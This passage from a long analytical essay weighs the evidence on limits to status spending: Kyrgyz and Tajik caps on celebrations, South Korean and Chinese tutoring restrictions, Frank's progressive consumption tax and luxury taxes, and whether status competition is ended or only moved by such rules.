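Kyrgyzstan's parliament twice rejected national limits on celebration spending, but the district of Uzgen adopted its own in 2011, and Nookat followed in 2012. Aldashev and Danzer call this a bottom-up reform in which communities agreed on lower spending. It was not purely voluntary, since Uzgen's by-law allowed fines of 25,000 to 50,000 soms (roughly $550 to $1,100). The economists cite anecdotal evidence that the real penalty was ostracism, with villagers refusing to attend later celebrations held by a family that had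 overspent.

The evidence on this reform comes from a survey of households interviewed five times between 2010 and 2016. No single district was an obvious comparison for Uzgen and Nookat, so the comparison group gives more weight to households elsewhere whose spending before the reform was similar to that of households in the two districts. Spending on ceremonies of all kinds in Uzgen and Nookat fell by about 64 per cent relative to this group.

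The economists also scored households on how much they trusted their neighbours, local officials and religious leaders. Spending fell by about 85 per cent in the more trusting half, while the estimated fall in the less trusting half was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The table gives each estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

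| Comparison | Estimated change in spending | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Tajikistan:** weddings against other ceremonies | −13% | −25% to +2% |
| **Tajikistan:** the same, places with a police station | −20% | −35% to −1% |
| **Tajikistan:** the same, places without one | +2% | −19% to +28% |
| **Tajikistan:** places with a station against places without | −26% | −46% to +1% |
| **Kyrgyzstan:** all households | −64% | −78% to −40% |
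| **Kyrgyzstan:** less trusting half | −11% | −57% to +88% |
| **Kyrgyzstan:** more trusting half | −85% | −93% to −66% |

### What the numbers can support

The Tajik estimates rest on roughly 500 weddings, and the confidence interval for the 26 per cent figure just includes zero. With only one survey from before the law, nobody can check whether spending in places with and without police stations was already diverging. Places with police stations were also much more urban. Aldashev and Danzer tried to rule out other explanations by repeating the calculation with fire stations, clinics, restaurants and other institutions in place of police stations, and none of the results was statistically significant. But the estimate for clinics and hospitals was a fall of about 22 per cent, close to the figure for police stations, which makes this check less reassuring.

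Families near a police station also had more reason to hide an illegal feast from an interviewer, which would make the law look more effective than it was. The economists treat other ceremonies as unaffected by the law, but IWPR's *Tajikistan*, a report by a non-profit that trains journalists, describes the 2007 legislation as also covering funerals and births. If families cut back on those too, comparing weddings with them would instead understate the fall in wedding spending.

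The Kyrgyz effect is much larger and statistically stronger, but it comes from only two districts, and again only one survey preceded the first reform. As a check, the economists pretended that Nookat's reform had begun a year early. The estimated effect was not significant, but it was still a fall of about 25 per cent, so spending there may already have been declining.

The 64 per cent figure also doesn't mean that a typical feast became 64 per cent cheaper. The analysis includes households that held no celebration in a given year, and on its scale a drop from some spending to none counts as a very large change. If spending is measured in dollars, cutting a $500 feast to $250 counts as a change of 0.7, while cancelling it counts as 6.9. The estimated effect was an average fall of about 1.0, which is roughly what would result if 15 in every 100 households cancelled a $500 feast and the rest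 changed nothing.

The study doesn't show that village agreements work better than police, because one estimate covers weddings and the other covers every kind of ceremony, and the comparison groups differ. Aldashev and Danzer calculate that Kyrgyzstan would save $24.20 a person each year if the whole country adopted the local rules, while Tajikistan's law saved $7.80. But the Kyrgyz figure depends on the rules working equally well everywhere, even where people don't trust one another.

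The difference between the more and less trusting households is the most informative result. It is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is consistent with ostracism as the penalty. A family that values its neighbours' company has much more to lose than one with few ties to the village if neighbours stay away from its next wedding. Ostracism therefore puts the most pressure on the people who would find it hardest to leave, and the survey doesn't show how many of them had wanted the limits.

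### Limousines, bribes and a billion dollars

Tajik families found ways around the law. Some grooms replaced old Russian cars with rented stretch limousines, which looked more impressive and carried more guests within the limit of four cars. Aldashev and Danzer report that the average value of imported cars rose by 70 to 100 per cent after the law took effect. Wedding limousines can't have been the only cause, since people import cars for many other reasons.

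Other families paid inspectors to stay away. A bribe cancels part of the saving and leaves the wedding as large as before. It also favours the rich, as the sociologist Bobojani Qayum told IWPR, because poorer families can't afford bribes and get fined instead.

The government nevertheless claimed that the law had saved households $1.6 billion between 2008 and 2013, and that the average cost of a wedding had fallen from over $1,800 to under $600. Aldashev and Danzer put the saving at about $323 million, a fifth of the official figure, without subtracting the cost of policing. They think the government counted savings in places where people were ignoring the law and overestimated how much the law had reduced wedding costs, which it put at 66 per cent and they put at 26 per cent.

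### Tajik enforcement since the study

The surveys ended in 2011, and Tajikistan has made the law much stricter since then. Library of Congress' *Tajikistan* (2018) describes a 2017 revision that limited weddings to 200 guests and three hours, made restaurant owners responsible for breaches, and banned engagement parties. Families could no longer serve food at funerals, and only close family could celebrate a circumcision. Government employees could lose their jobs if they or their relatives broke the rules. Thompson's *Tajik government finds that being party pooper is profitable* (2026) gives a limit of 150 guests for most occasions.

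A further revision in 2024 extended the law well beyond spending. According to Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan introduces heavy fines for the law streamlining traditions, celebrations and ceremonies*, the revision banned clothing that doesn't conform to national culture, a rule aimed mostly at the hijab, and stopped children from going house to house to offer greetings on the two main Islamic holidays. Fines can now reach 100,000 somoni. Children's holiday visits cost families very little, so saving money can't be the main reason for forbidding them. A government that already had inspectors, permits and fines for extravagant weddings could easily use them to enforce its views on religion and dress.

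Tajikistan enforces its celebrations law extensively. Officials registered 35,699 celebrations in the first half of 2026 and carried out 8,661 raids, about one for every four celebrations, according to Avesta.tj's *Almost 700 People Fined for Breaking Celebrations Law in Tajikistan* (2026). The interior ministry counted 606 violations in the same period, 58 more than a year earlier, according to *Violations of Celebrations Law Rise in Tajikistan* (2026) from the state news agency Khovar. The increase could mean that more families were breaking the law or that the police were catching more of them.

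Tajiks may celebrate birthdays only with relatives, and the police enforce this rule against even small gatherings. In February 2026 Amirdjon Kholmatov, aged 29, had a birthday meal with several friends in his own restaurant and livestreamed parts of it in videos that got about 1,500 views. Thompson reports that a court fined him 117,000 somoni, about three years' average pay. Avesta.tj's *Young Woman in Dushanbe Held Liable for Celebrating Her Birthday* (2026) reports that in July Dushanbe police took action against a young woman who had celebrated her birthday in a restaurant with a large group of friends.

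The interior ministry defended Kholmatov's fine by arguing that such displays could lead others to imitate them. This is close to Frank's argument about positional externalities, and a penalty based on audience size fits that argument, since a party that nobody sees can't make anyone else's look shabby. But it is hard to believe that 1,500 views of a birthday meal did harm worth three years' pay. Social media also makes enforcement easy but arbitrary, because the police find people who post videos and miss those who don't.

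Many Tajiks believe that the law doesn't apply to the powerful. About seven years after it passed, residents told IWPR that nobody had stopped a senior official's three-day wedding party or a government employee's reception with more than 300 guests. A photographer who worked at officials' weddings had never seen inspectors at the lavish ones. Inspectors did check ordinary families' weddings. They fined one groom $800 for cooking too much rice, and at another wedding a guest who had eaten with everyone else turned out to be a government agent.

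These are individual accounts, and an official of the religious affairs committee, which oversees the law, told IWPR that everyone was equal before it. High rank has not always protected people. The director of the national library lost his job in 2017 after a court found that he had broken the law. But if the residents are right, Tajikistan's formally equal cap works in practice more like the European laws that reserved luxuries for higher ranks.

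Even obeying the law can be expensive. Caprio (2024), in *Traditions imposed by law in Dusanbe*, describes permits, medical checks for the couple and contracts between the families. A Dushanbe resident said police interrupted his father's funeral gathering, although he held it in a place the authorities had set aside, and fined him more than the whole event cost. The anthropologist Elena Borisova, quoted by Thompson, found that people generally agreed with the government's criticism of ostentatious weddings but complained that the trouble the law caused them outweighed the money it saved.

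The opposition politician Sharofiddin Gadoev says fines have become a good way to fill the state budget. In 2025, courts imposed $1.16 million in fines and collected about $740,000. This revenue is too small to explain the policy on its own, but it could influence the officials who decide whom to fine.

Uzbekistan has tried similar limits since 1998, when President Islam Karimov dismissed a senior tax official over an extravagant family wedding and then issued a decree against lavish ceremonies. The ethnographer Larina (2023), in *"Restrictive Laws" of Uzbekistan*, interviewed people there between 2019 and 2022 and concluded that such laws had not succeeded because people found many ways to adapt. Politics also affected how officials used the laws. In 2017, a week after a new president criticised wasteful weddings, the mayor of Tashkent announced new restrictions. The president then complained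 that the mayor's haste had made people angry with him.

### South Korea's tutoring ban

Tutoring is harder to limit fairly than weddings because some of it teaches children something useful. A family that stops paying for lessons while others continue may also reduce its child's chances of getting into university.

In 1980 South Korea banned almost all private tutoring. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who had recently taken power, wanted to stop rich families from buying an advantage in university entrance exams and to relieve other parents of the cost of keeping up. His government also worried that schoolteachers were neglecting their classes to give paid lessons. Some families kept hiring tutors in secret, and the government gradually relaxed the ban. The Cato Institute's *You'll Never Guess What South Korea Frowns Upon* reports that university students could work as tutors from 1989, and that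 secondary school pupils could attend courses at licensed private academies, called hagwon, from 1991.

The Constitutional Court struck down the rest of the ban on 27 April 2000, in case 98Hun-Ka16. The court has nine justices, and at least six must agree before it can overturn a law, as I-CONnect's *Developments in South Korean Constitutional Law* explains. It used a proportionality test, which asks four questions about a law that restricts a basic right:

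1. Does the law have a legitimate purpose?
2. Does it help to achieve that purpose?
3. Could a less restrictive law achieve it?
4. Do the benefits outweigh what people lose?

The court accepted that the government could try to calm excessive competition and reduce the burden on parents, and that a ban might help. But the law failed the third question because it prohibited tutoring in general and then listed exceptions. A narrower law could have targeted the very expensive lessons that worried the government, while this one stopped harmless lessons too. It also failed the fourth question because it took too much freedom from children who wanted to learn and from parents, whose right to direct their children's education had priority outside school.

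The court's reasoning works better if the problem is inequality than if it is waste. Expensive lessons give rich children an advantage that others can't afford, so banning only those lessons could narrow the gap. But in a wasteful race, cheap lessons do damage too, so a government trying to stop the race would have reason to restrict them. It would also need evidence that pupils learn little of value in them.

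The legal scholar Choi Dai-kwon criticised the court in *Legal Decision-Making and Social Sciences* (2000) for deciding the case formalistically, with too little attention to research on society. The third question, whether a milder law would have worked as well, is partly empirical because the answer depends on how families respond to each kind of limit.

### Curfews and tests for four-year-olds

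South Korea then turned to narrower rules. *A Review of the Constitutionality of Hagwon Curfews* reports that in 2009 every province and major city except North Jeolla required academies to close by 10 p.m. or midnight. A curfew is less intrusive than a ban. It resembles Mill's nine-hour working day because each pupil can stop for the day, knowing that the academies have sent the others home too.

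The Constitutional Court upheld the curfews in 2009 and again in 2016. *On the legal reasoning involving private education in the Constitutional Court* argues that the court had changed its view of the constitution and was not merely judging a milder law. In 2000 it had treated private education as a personal freedom that the state could restrict only exceptionally and temporarily. In the later cases it emphasised the state's duty to act. The dissenting justices in 2016 defended private teaching as individual and creative, unlike the uniform teaching in schools. That year the court also unanimously upheld a ban on private schools teaching most subjects in English to first and second graders, accepting it as a way to prevent excessive tutoring (Chung 2016, *English immersion bans constitutional*).

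Inspectors couldn't visit every academy each night, so in 2009 the government began paying people who reported violations. Koreans nicknamed them "hakparazzi", a blend of hagwon and paparazzi. The rewards gave strangers a financial reason to watch where children went in the evening. French sumptuary laws had similarly given informers a share of the fine.

The curfew seems to have changed where pupils studied more than how much their parents spent. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea*, by the economists Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi, compared regions that introduced curfews at different times and found no significant overall reduction in the hours or money families spent on tutoring. High school pupils, who were closest to the university entrance exam, made more use of other kinds of tutoring. Such a rule may still help younger children get to bed earlier, but it doesn't save families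 much money if they hire someone to teach at home instead.

South Korea's newest restriction applies to tests for preschoolers. Some academies used entrance tests to select these children or sort them into classes, and parents called these tests the "four-year-olds' exam" and the "seven-year-olds' exam". In October 2026 the government banned written, oral, practical and interview tests for preschoolers, according to Kim Hyo-jin's *Medical School Classes from Age Four?* (2026). Anyone who tutors preschoolers privately must now notify the local education office.

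This rule targets the ranking of children. If academies can't test four-year-olds, parents have less reason to pay for lessons that prepare them for the test. But a popular academy still has more applicants than places, and unless it uses a lottery or a waiting list, it has an incentive to test children under another name.

Edaily's *"Age-Four Exam" Banned, but Disguised Tests Are Rife* (2026) found academies replacing written tests with interviews or trial lessons less than two weeks after the ban took effect. Most regional education offices had not yet set penalties, according to Edaily's *Tricks Abound Despite "Age-Four Exam" Ban* (2026), so they had little basis for punishing academies they caught. The education ministry responded the same day by promising intensive inspections and pressing the regional offices to change their rules, according to Edaily's *Education Ministry to Inspect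 Disguised "Age-Four Exams"* (2026).

It is too early to judge the ban by its effect on families. *Spending on Age-Four and Age-Seven Exams to Be Revealed* (Kim Yong-jae, 2026) reports that from 2027 the government will publish an annual survey of how much parents spend on tutoring before their children start school, and why. The survey should eventually help, but it will begin after the ban, so it can't provide a comparable figure for the years before the ban.

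### China's closure of tutoring companies

In July 2021, China went further than South Korea's curfews with a policy known as "double reduction", which aimed to cut both homework and tutoring. It covered children in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Companies that taught them core school subjects had to become non-profits, and could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach at weekends or during school holidays. Schools had to limit homework and offer supervised activities after class.

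The number of companies teaching school subjects in person fell quickly, from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000 by early 2022, according to officials. But these figures count licensed businesses, not lessons or household spending, and a teacher who loses a job at a company can still teach in pupils' homes. The education ministry expected this, and within two months of the announcement it told local officials to look for tutors working as live-in teachers or under the guise of housekeeping services. In 2023 it introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for illegal tutoring.

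Press reports described parents in large cities paying more for secret lessons than they had paid for legal ones. These reports are good evidence that an underground market existed, but not of its size. They also tend to miss families that stopped paying for tutoring and were glad to save the money.

Closing tutoring companies could reduce the number of children in tutoring and still widen the gap between rich and poor. Suppose a teacher earns 600 an hour by teaching a class of twenty, so each family pays 30. After the company closes, the teacher secretly takes one pupil and charges 900, partly to cover the risk of a fine. Nineteen families save 30 each, but their children lose the class. The twentieth family pays 870 more, and its child now has a private tutor and fewer rivals. Total spending rises from 600 to 900 an hour.

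The result would be better if most families had paid for the class only because others did, and if few could find or afford a secret tutor. The after-school sessions could also help poorer children if they replaced some of the teaching those children had lost. However, the policy kept the exam, taken at about 15, that sorts pupils into academic and vocational high schools, so parents who feared it before 2021 had the same reason to look for a tutor afterwards.

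## Taxing consumption instead of forbidding it

When China closed its tutoring companies, families could still buy secret lessons at a higher price, and tutors kept the difference. A tax also raises the price, but the government collects the difference and can return it to families or spend it on schools. Frank's main proposal is a progressive consumption tax, which taxes income minus saving at rates that rise with consumption.

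### From a tax return to a smaller mansion

A shop that charges sales tax doesn't know how much its customer has spent that year, so it can't charge big spenders a higher rate. Frank's tax uses an annual return instead, much like an income tax. Frank, in *Progressive Consumption Tax*, sets out the steps:

1. A family reports its income for the year.
2. It subtracts whatever it saved.
3. It subtracts a standard deduction, such as $30,000 for a family of four.
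4. It pays tax on the rest, at rates that start low and rise steeply.

A family that earns $50,000 and saves $5,000 has $15,000 left to be taxed after the deduction. At a starting rate of 10 per cent it owes $1,500, which Frank says was about half what it would have paid in income tax. Nobody has to add up receipts, because any income the family didn't save went on consumption or tax. Borrowing has to count as negative saving, or a family could escape the tax on a wedding by paying for it with a loan.

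The top rates have to be high. Shaviro (2016) points out that at equal rates a consumption tax is less progressive than an income tax, because the rich save a larger share of what they have. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, reproduce a schedule Frank published in 1999, in which rates rise from 20 per cent on the first $40,000 of taxable consumption to 70 per cent above $500,000. In this version families also subtract the tax itself, so the rates apply only to what they spend on goods and services. A family that earned $180,000 and saved $25,800 would owe $24,200. If it then drew on its savings to spend another $10,000 on a wedding, it would owe $3,400 more.

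A consumption tax of 100 per cent doubles prices but still leaves people a reward for extra work, unlike an income tax of 100 per cent. In an example published by PBS, a family that spends $10 million a year considers adding a $2 million wing to its mansion. With a top rate of 100 per cent, the wing would cost $4 million. The family could instead use the $2 million it had planned to spend to build a $1 million wing and pay $1 million in tax.

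A family that scaled back alone would fall behind its neighbours. But as The Progressive Post's *The Progressive Consumption Tax* explains, other rich families face the same price and also scale back, so the smaller wing looks as impressive as the larger one would have. Frank expects this restraint to spread to less wealthy families, as he thinks the taste for bigger houses did.

In the wedding example, a lavish wedding costs 6,000 more than a plain one and is worth 8,000 in standing, so the tax has to raise the extra cost by more than a third to change what families choose. At 32 per cent, the extra cost is 7,920 and both families still hold lavish weddings, while at 34 per cent it is 8,040 and both choose plain ones. On Frank's 1999 schedule, the rate rises from 32 to 34 per cent at $100,000 of taxable consumption. If the example were in dollars, families below that level would still hold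 lavish weddings and would pay the tax as well.

Even this calculation overstates the tax's effect, because it assumes that a family that holds a plain wedding puts the difference to an untaxed use. If the family spent the money on a new kitchen that year, it would pay the same rate, so the tax would give it no reason to prefer the kitchen to the wedding. If it saved the money, it would pay the tax when it spent the savings. Rising rates help a little, since a wedding concentrates spending in one year and can push a family into a higher bracket. But the tax discourages display most reliably among people whose alternative is to work less, give the money away, or never spend it.

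### No official list of luxuries

Frank described his tax as essentially a luxury tax that avoids having to define luxuries. He thought taxing particular goods would be arbitrary and would start a wasteful political fight over which goods to include. His tax instead relies on a guess that the last dollars the biggest spenders spend in a year are the most likely to go on luxuries that other people feel they have to match.

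Kim doubts this, because a purchase can be easy to do without and still put no pressure on others. A millionaire who collects old maps may put no pressure on anyone, but the tax would charge the collector a higher rate than an ordinary family that does put pressure on others by outbidding its neighbours for a house near a good school.

Landes raises a more serious problem. People who are chronically ill or disabled, or who look after someone who is, may have to spend a lot for reasons unrelated to status, and Frank's tax would charge them for their bad luck. A government could exempt medical and care costs, but officials would then need a list after all. That list would be easier to write, because officials can judge whether someone needs a wheelchair more easily than whether someone bought a car to impress the neighbours.

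### Kaldor's tax and the USA Tax

McClure and Lee note that no country has tried Frank's version. The nearest precedent is the tax on personal expenditure that the British economist Nicholas Kaldor advised India to adopt in the 1950s. Kaldor used an old argument, which Landes also discusses, that people should pay tax on what they take out of society's common pool and not on what they put in. When the bill came before the Parliament of India (1957), a speaker called it the first tax of its kind in the modern world.

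India levied the tax from 1958 to 1966, with an interruption, and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) levied one from 1959 to 1963. India's tax raised very little. Indian Liberals' *Nicholas Kaldor* cites a critic who wrote in 1962 that it had raised 900,000 rupees (about $190,000 at the time) in its first year and would raise an estimated 9 million in 1961–62, at a disproportionate administrative cost.

India's expenditure tax probably raised little money because of how it was designed and run, rather than because it succeeded in discouraging luxury. The government set rates different from those Kaldor had proposed and allowed generous deductions. People were asking for special treatment even before the bill passed. In the debate recorded in Parliament of India's *Expenditure Tax Bill* (1957), one speaker wanted an extra allowance for foreigners living in India, who had to pay for things like their children's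 schooling in their home countries. India's experience suggests that such a tax works badly with an undeveloped tax system and many exceptions, but it is little evidence of whether a well-run tax would reduce status competition.

In 1995 the American senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Pete Domenici, a Republican, proposed the USA Tax, short for "unlimited savings allowance". Households would have deducted all their net saving from their income and paid rates of up to 40 per cent on the rest. The top rate was equivalent to adding about 67 per cent to prices, close to Frank's top rate of 70 per cent. But the senators wanted to encourage saving and investment, and they applied the top rate to far more households than Frank did. Congress did not pass the bill.

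### The American luxury tax

Congress had already tried taxing particular luxuries. A 1990 law imposed a 10 per cent tax on cars, boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs, charged only on the part of the price above a threshold. Boat builders blamed it for job losses, although the country was also in a recession. In 1993 Congress repealed the tax except on cars, where it lasted until 2002.

In *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China* (2014), the economist David Jinkins estimated how the car tax affected people's welfare. He combined 160,617 records of American household spending with a survey that asked how soon people would notice if a new acquaintance spent more than average on various things. If people care what others infer from their purchases, they should spend more on things that others notice. His model compares groups who notice different things, such as younger and older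 people, to separate this motive from simply liking cars.

Jinkins found that the tax made nearly all American households slightly better off. Only about 2 in 10,000 lost, and they were the ones who loved cars most. According to Jinkins, the rich gain from such taxes because they waste less on display, and the poor gain because they receive a share of the revenue. This comes close to the agreement everyone would accept, which seemed hard to find in Hopkins's model.

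The result comes from a simulation, though, not from comparing people's lives before and after the tax. It depends on assumptions about how tastes vary, and its explanation of why the poor gain assumes the government returns the revenue. Jinkins also found that the wish to impress others was fairly weak in both America and China, so the gains were small. His estimate supports a modest tax on conspicuous goods better than Frank's claim of enormous waste.

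### Who pays for a status symbol

Some economists have argued that a luxury tax could leave buyers no worse off. Ng called luxuries that people value for their price "diamond goods". If someone wants a diamond because it cost $100,000, a five-carat stone that costs $50,000 plus $50,000 in tax should be as satisfying as an untaxed ten-carat stone at $100,000, and the government gains $50,000. The theory doesn't require an audience, because a giver and recipient may value a gift for what it cost even if nobody else knows about it.

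Kim tests the idea by imagining that the United States doubles the price of luxury cars with a tax, while Europe doesn't tax them. A Porsche costs $100,000 in America and $50,000 in Europe, and a Ferrari costs $200,000 in America and $100,000 in Europe. American cars carry an unforgeable stamp showing that the owner paid the tax. If these cars were diamond goods, nobody would import one, because an untaxed Porsche would be worth only half as much to its owner as a taxed one. Kim argues that people would actually rush to import untaxed cars, and that a driver who boasted about the stamp would look foolish.

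This is a good objection to the idea that people value a high price for its own sake. Kim adds that the trick might work if buyers didn't know about the tax, but a democratic government shouldn't rely on a tax it can't openly explain.

Bagwell and Bernheim (1992), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, assume, more plausibly, that people want others to think they are rich. In their model, some brands are no better than the cheap ones but sell for far more than they cost to make, because paying the price proves that the buyer has money. Suppose a handbag costs 200 to make and sells for 1,000. If the government adds a tax of 300, buyers still want a bag that costs them 1,000, so the maker has to cut the pre-tax price to 700 and pays the whole tax out of profit.

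Some evidence supports this. In 1991 Rolls-Royce, Jaguar and BMW offered to refund the American luxury tax to their customers, though Jaguar excluded its cheapest model. But companies also offer discounts when sales are slow, and Bagwell and Bernheim call the evidence anecdotal. Their result also depends on bankruptcy protection. Without it, the rich in the model would show off by buying more of the cheap brand instead of overpaying for the expensive one.

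If the model is right, a luxury tax is an excellent way to raise money but does not reduce display. Buyers still pay the same price for the same handbag, so their neighbours feel just as outshone.

### Paying to opt out of a dress code

A tax can also change what people learn about one another. In *Taxes and the Division of Social Status*, Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto (2023) model a society with equal numbers of rich and poor people, in which only the rich buy status goods. An observer who notices a person's status goods knows that the person is rich, while an observer who notices none thinks the person is equally likely to be rich or poor.

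If α is the fraction of the available status goods that a rich person buys, and q is the number an observer would notice on average if the rich person bought them all, the chance that the observer notices none is e^(−qα). A poor person gets a share ½e^(−qα) of the total benefit of being thought rich, and a rich person gets the rest. The table shows the shares when q is 2.

| Status goods the rich buy | Chance of noticing none | Poor person's share of status | Rich person's share |
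|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 14% | 7% | 93% |
| **Half** | 37% | 18% | 82% |
| **None** | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a tax makes the rich buy fewer status goods, people without those goods are less likely to be assumed poor, which raises the status of the poor. Bastani and colleagues assume that the government wants to help the poor. If it cares only about their material consumption, it should choose the tax rate that raises the most money. If it also gives any weight to their status, it should set a higher rate and accept less revenue. If it values their status as much as they do, it should tax status goods so heavily that nobody buys them, even though the tax then raises nothing. Bastani and colleagues say this last result depends on a simplification, and that in a more general model the tax would raise some revenue and make status somewhat more equal.

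Their later version, *Rethinking Commodity Taxation* (Bastani, Blumkin and Micheletto, 2024), illustrates the choice with school uniforms. A compulsory uniform hides which pupils are rich. The school could instead charge families to opt out and spend the fees on tutoring for everyone. Poorer pupils would gain lessons but could no longer hide that they were poorer, because pupils whose families had paid would be wearing expensive clothes. Florence made the same exchange when it let people register forbidden garments for a fee.

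The benefit of the doubt matters most among strangers. Neighbours and colleagues, the people Frank thinks we mostly compare ourselves with, usually have other ways of knowing who is rich.

Kim is sceptical of most arguments for luxury taxes but offers one of his own. Many people may privately find ostentation distasteful but say nothing, for fear of sounding envious. They would learn from a tax that others agree. They might then disapprove more openly, and people who show off would win less admiration. The rate could be low, because the social norm would discourage ostentation more than the tax itself.

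The tax could also send the opposite message. Kim mentions that brothel owners in Nevada have long lobbied the state to tax them, because paying tax would make their business look legitimate. People who pay a luxury tax may likewise feel entitled to show off. By the time a government identifies a status symbol, the rich may have stopped buying it, and ordinary families may be buying it simply because it's good. A government could also use the tax to stir up hatred of the rich, or to punish tastes that the majority dislikes. A publicity campaign could spread the intended message without some of these risks, though a law may be more convincing evidence of what people think.

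### Luxuries that everyone ends up buying

McClure and Lee argue that Frank ignores how often luxuries become ordinary goods. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909, when few people outside the wealthy could afford one. By 1924 it cost about $260, and nearly half of American households owned one. The first mobile phones were bulky luxuries for the rich, whose purchases helped pay for the experiments that led to cheap smartphones. A heavy tax on the early buyers might have delayed both affordable cars and cheap smartphones.

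Frank had answered a similar objection from Kashdan and Klein in 2006. He argued that his tax would move spending from consumption to investment without reducing the total, leaving more money for research. Incomes would grow faster, and people would eventually consume more than they would have without the tax.

McClure and Lee reply that factories and skills can't simply move from one use to another, and that companies learn what to invent from what customers buy. They also object that Frank's tax treats an $80,000 car that lasts 18 years the same as an $80,000 cruise that lasts 154 days, although the car is partly an investment. A government could deal with the last problem by spreading the tax on a car over its life.

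Frank's answer is persuasive about research in general, but it doesn't show that companies would still develop new consumer products if their first customers faced a 70 per cent tax. The objection applies much less to weddings, because a rich family's extra flowers and champagne don't lead to a better or cheaper wedding for anyone else. Frank's tax applies to new inventions and bigger parties alike, and Kim doubts that a government with a list could identify future necessities.

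### Fortunes, loopholes and the first year

If the rich save what they would have spent on mansions, their fortunes grow. Landes warns that great wealth can buy political power, and that the capacity to interfere in other people's lives is a threat even if the rich behave well. People also compare fortunes directly. A billionaire who gives up a yacht to climb the rich list is still competing, though the money may finance something useful in the meantime. McClure and Lee report a reviewer's suggestion that families who can't profitably spend on display or leave a fortune may cultivate connections to get their children into elite universities.

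Frank could answer that his tax is meant to curb wasteful spending, not inequality of wealth. Landes doesn't think that is enough, because Frank's own evidence suggests that people also suffer from being less wealthy than others. Adding a tax on wealth or inheritance would answer much of this objection, but it would be less simple than replacing the income tax with a single new tax.

The tax would also change how people cheat. A family could describe a painting or a holiday home as an investment, charge a party to its company, or spend its money abroad. Tax offices already deal with similar tricks, but under Frank's tax they would have to check saving as carefully as income, since every dollar falsely reported as saved would lower the family's tax bill. Automated checks of bank records could help, but they would reduce privacy somewhat.

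Introducing the tax raises a problem of fairness for retired people, who paid income tax on their earnings and would pay tax again when they spent their savings. A government could exempt existing savings, but that would help the richest most and let them spend untaxed for years. Frank suggested in 2011 that Congress should pass the tax at once but phase it in only after the economy had recovered from the recession, so that people would hurry to spend before it began. That might help in a slump, but people would also rush to build the mansions that the tax is meant to discourage.

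### Taxing consumption when AI does the work

Recent proposals to tax consumption in response to AI are meant to raise revenue rather than curb status competition. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages and would lose revenue if AI did much of the work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that consumption taxes could then become a main source of revenue. They think even these taxes might later be inadequate if AI systems themselves used a growing share of resources, and they consider taxing those systems too. Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy ideas includes introducing or modernising value-added taxes, which businesses collect at each stage of production and customers ultimately pay.

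A value-added tax at a single rate would do little to reduce status competition. It raises the price of every wedding by the same percentage, and at 20 per cent the families in the wedding example would still hold lavish ones. A finance ministry wants people to keep buying what it taxes, but someone trying to end a wasteful race wants them to stop and should welcome a fall in revenue.

The loss of wages would also weaken the case for Frank's tax, which rests partly on the claim that people work too long to outspend one another. If AI did the work, there would be no long hours to cut. Taxes on particular luxuries, however, might become easier to defend. Kim cites the standard economic finding that a well-designed income tax can redistribute money more efficiently than special taxes on luxuries, but that finding matters less when there is little labour income to tax. Korinek and Lockwood also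 conclude that taxing different goods at different rates could become more useful.

### A tax or a cap

In the wedding example, a tax and a cap are two ways to get the same plain weddings, but they require quite different things of families and officials.

| | Cap on weddings | Luxury tax | Progressive consumption tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a family may do** | Spend up to the limit | Buy anything, but pay more for listed goods | Buy anything, but pay more as total spending rises |
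| **What officials must know** | What happened at the wedding | Who sold listed goods, and at what price | The family's income and saving for the year |
| **What officials must judge** | Whether the wedding broke the rules | Which goods are luxuries | What counts as saving, and which costs to exempt |

Enforcing Frank's tax requires more information about a family's finances than enforcing a cap does, but much less about how the family lives. The tax office doesn't have to know that there was a wedding, so it has no reason to send an agent to count the guests or weigh the rice. Officials also have fewer chances to treat families differently because of who they are, although a rich family with a good accountant may still do better than a poor family without one.

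A family that wants a big party for its own sake can still have one if it pays the tax, whereas a cap forbids it. This freedom is worth more to the rich. At a rate of 100 per cent, the 10,000 wedding costs 20,000, which a very rich family can easily afford. A cap would make that family's wedding as plain as its neighbours', but the tax lets it go on outshining them. The neighbours are compensated only by whatever the government does with the extra 10,000.

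## Whether status competition can be ended or only moved

Displacement is the movement of status competition from a restricted activity to an unrestricted one. A limit on how lavish weddings can be stops a very rich family from outshining its neighbours at the reception, but the family can still buy a boat. In response to restrictions, Tajik grooms rented limousines, Chinese tutors worked in secret, and Florentine women wore a fur that the law hadn't named.

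The objection goes beyond loopholes and holds that, if people want rank itself, closing one contest raises the return to another. While weddings differ, guests can rank families by them and have little reason to compare honeymoons, so having the better honeymoon might be worth only 1,000. Once every wedding is plain, guests who still want to rank the families need something else to compare, and the better honeymoon may be worth the full 8,000.

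The claim that status competition only moves assumes that one source of status can replace another. *Never Enough* (Bursztyn, Rawcliffe and Voth, 2026) provides some evidence of this, reporting that fighter pilots' medals served as substitutes for other forms of status. Substitution may be harder with weddings. If guests never hear about the honeymoon, a couple can't impress them by spending more on it, so part of the competition ends.

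### What the replacement costs

Even if the whole competition moves elsewhere, a cap on wedding spending can still help. The cap saves each family 6,000 on the wedding. Suppose each family then spends an extra c on the new contest and gets something worth g from it, apart from rank. Each family is better off by 6,000 − c + g.

| What families compete over instead | Extra cost to each (c) | Benefit to each (g) | Effect of the cap on each |
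|---|---|---|---|
| **Honeymoon photographs** | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 better off |
| **The honeymoon itself** | 6,000 | 0 | No change |
| **Gifts to the local school** | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 better off |
| **A second party abroad** | 7,500 | 0 | 1,500 worse off |

The party abroad costs more than the lavish wedding it replaces, but families still hold it because outshining the neighbours is worth 8,000 to them. Officials can't easily cap the party too, because it is harder for them to see.

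The worst replacement is a contest that guests hear all about but officials don't. A contest that guests are less likely to notice is much less of a problem. If they notice a lavish honeymoon only half the time, outshining the neighbours is worth 4,000 on average, and no family will pay 6,000 for it.

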